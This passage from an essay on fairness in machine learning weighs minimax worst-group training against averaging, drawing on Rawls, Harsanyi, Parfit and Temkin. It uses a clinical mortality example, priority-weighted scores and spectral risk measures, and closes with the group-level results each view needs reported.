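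Martinez and colleagues' results show that minimax has drawbacks of its own. They used clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 |
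| Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equality | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The final adjustment lowered the average by almost four points without helping the worst group. Minimax lowered the average by 13 points compared with standard training. Because the groups depend on the outcome, much of the improvement in the worst group probably comes from predicting death more often, which also causes more false alarms.

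### Rawls, Harsanyi and the case against minimax

The minimax rule resembles the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. He argues that they would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should maximise expected well-being, which means maximising the average. He thought it irrational to judge a choice only by its worst outcome, since that would mean turning down an excellent job in another city for a dull one at home because the flight might crash. In the four-model example, a person who didn't know which group they belonged to could expect 98% accuracy from S and 94.25% from R. Choosing R would lower expected accuracy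 by almost four points to raise the worst case from 79% to 80%.

Minimax also gives the worst group unlimited weight, however small it is. If the small group had 100 members out of ten million, S would get about 400,000 more cases right in the large group and one fewer in the small group, and minimax would still favour R. Temkin notes that some critics fault the difference principle for allowing vast gains for the better-off in return for tiny gains for the worse-off, while others fault it for not allowing the better-off to gain unless the worse-off do too.

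Another of Harsanyi's examples involves two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only briefly longer with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would give the drug to the patient with cancer, because that patient is worse off. Minimax training has the same problem with groups that are hard for every model, which worst-group regret is designed to handle.

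Rawls thought that looking only at the worst case made sense when people have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He did not recommend it for ordinary gambles. A developer with usage logs can estimate the probabilities. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the stakes. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 79% is tolerable, but a medical model that was right for only 10% of a group might not be.

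He also objected that maximising a total or average treats separate people as if they were one person, whose gains can make up for their losses. This objection is a stronger argument for minimax in machine learning because it applies even when the probabilities are known. It is strongest when errors are serious and people can't choose their group or avoid the system.

But Rawls wrote in 1974 that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. A hospital choosing between R and S therefore can't settle the matter by appealing to Rawls. A government choosing a model to decide who receives welfare benefits would be closer to what he had in mind.

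### Extra but finite weight for the worse-off

Parfit describes an intermediate position, the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small benefit to worse-off people. The priority someone gets depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

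On the Priority View, Q is in no respect better than R, so the levelling-down objection does not apply. Temkin thinks this advantage over egalitarianism may be smaller than it looks. He presents the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that the extra moral value of helping the worse-off is not a benefit to anyone in particular. If that is right, the Priority View also conflicts with the Slogan.

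An evaluator can apply the idea by raising each group's error rate to a power q before averaging:

score = p₁e₁^q + p₂e₂^q + … + p_K e_K^q

Here p_k is group k's share, e_k is its error rate in per cent, and a lower score is better. With q = 1, the score is the average error, and a higher q gives more weight to high error rates.

| q | Score of R | Score of S | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 2.0 | S |
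| 2 | 43.75 | 23.0 | S |
| 3 | 519 | 464 | S |
| 4 | 8,594 | 9,725 | R |

As q increases further, the largest error rate dominates the score, so minimax is the extreme case. R is better than S only if a case in the small group counts more than 76 times as much as one in the large group, so anyone who finds that ratio excessive should prefer S.

Spectral risk measures also give extra but finite weight to the worst losses. If each case's loss is its group's error rate, R has a mean loss of 5.75 and a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%, while S has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 21. An equal mix of the two measures gives 12.9 for R and 11.5 for S. R does better only if CVaR gets more than 79% of the weight, which is again equivalent to counting each case in the small group more than 76 times.

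Spectral weights differ from the Priority View in one respect. They depend on a loss's rank, and therefore on how other people fare. The equal mix can also be written as

mean + ½ × (CVaR − mean)

The second term measures inequality. Moving from R to Q reduces the difference between CVaR and the mean from 14.25 to 0 but worsens the total score from 12.9 to 20. This matches Temkin's view that levelling down is better in one respect and worse overall. Levelling down raises some losses without lowering any, which can't improve the score under any spectral measure.

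### When parity itself matters

Some researchers defend equal error rates for their own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of a prediction error than others. Defenders of parity more often point to its effects.

Pareto dominance on a performance measure is a reliable guide only if one group's gain does not come at another's expense. This condition fails most clearly when groups compete for scarce goods. Suppose 100 qualified people from each of two groups apply for 100 jobs, and the employer fills the jobs by lottery from those a screening model recognises as qualified. If the model recognises 80 people in each group, every qualified applicant has a 50% chance of a job. If a new model recognises 95 in the first group and still 80 in the second, the chance rises to 54% in the first group and falls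 to 46% in the second. The new model dominates the old one on recall, but it harms the second group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unfair advantage can be justified in such cases, but not when the good is something like early detection of cancer, which doctors can offer to one patient without denying it to another.

Levelling down can also be a temporary way to apply pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could likewise withhold a model that works well only for the better-off group, which would give its customers a reason to pay for improvements for everyone.

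Equal treatment can express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group had a city pool to use. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the case to show that levelling down can reinforce stigma. People who value parity because it expresses equal respect therefore have their own reason to object to some forms of levelling down.

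### What each view requires from a report

Published results often give only overall accuracy and a gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise this because readers can't tell who gained or lost. The views discussed here require different information.

| View | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Average | The average score and the mix of cases behind it |
| Equality | Every group's score before and after any adjustment, the rate that the developer equalised, and the reason parity matters for this use |
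| Pareto dominance | Every group's score for each candidate model, including the model before any fairness method |
| Minimax | The worst group's score, the full list of groups, and the tie-break |
| Leximin | All group scores, sorted from worst to best |
| Priority | Group scores and sizes, the weights, and how far the weights could change before another model won |
| Minimum standard | The minimum, the reason for choosing it, and whether each group meets it |

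All of these views also require a measure of uncertainty, because a one-point difference like that between R and S could easily be due to chance when the small group has 500 test cases.
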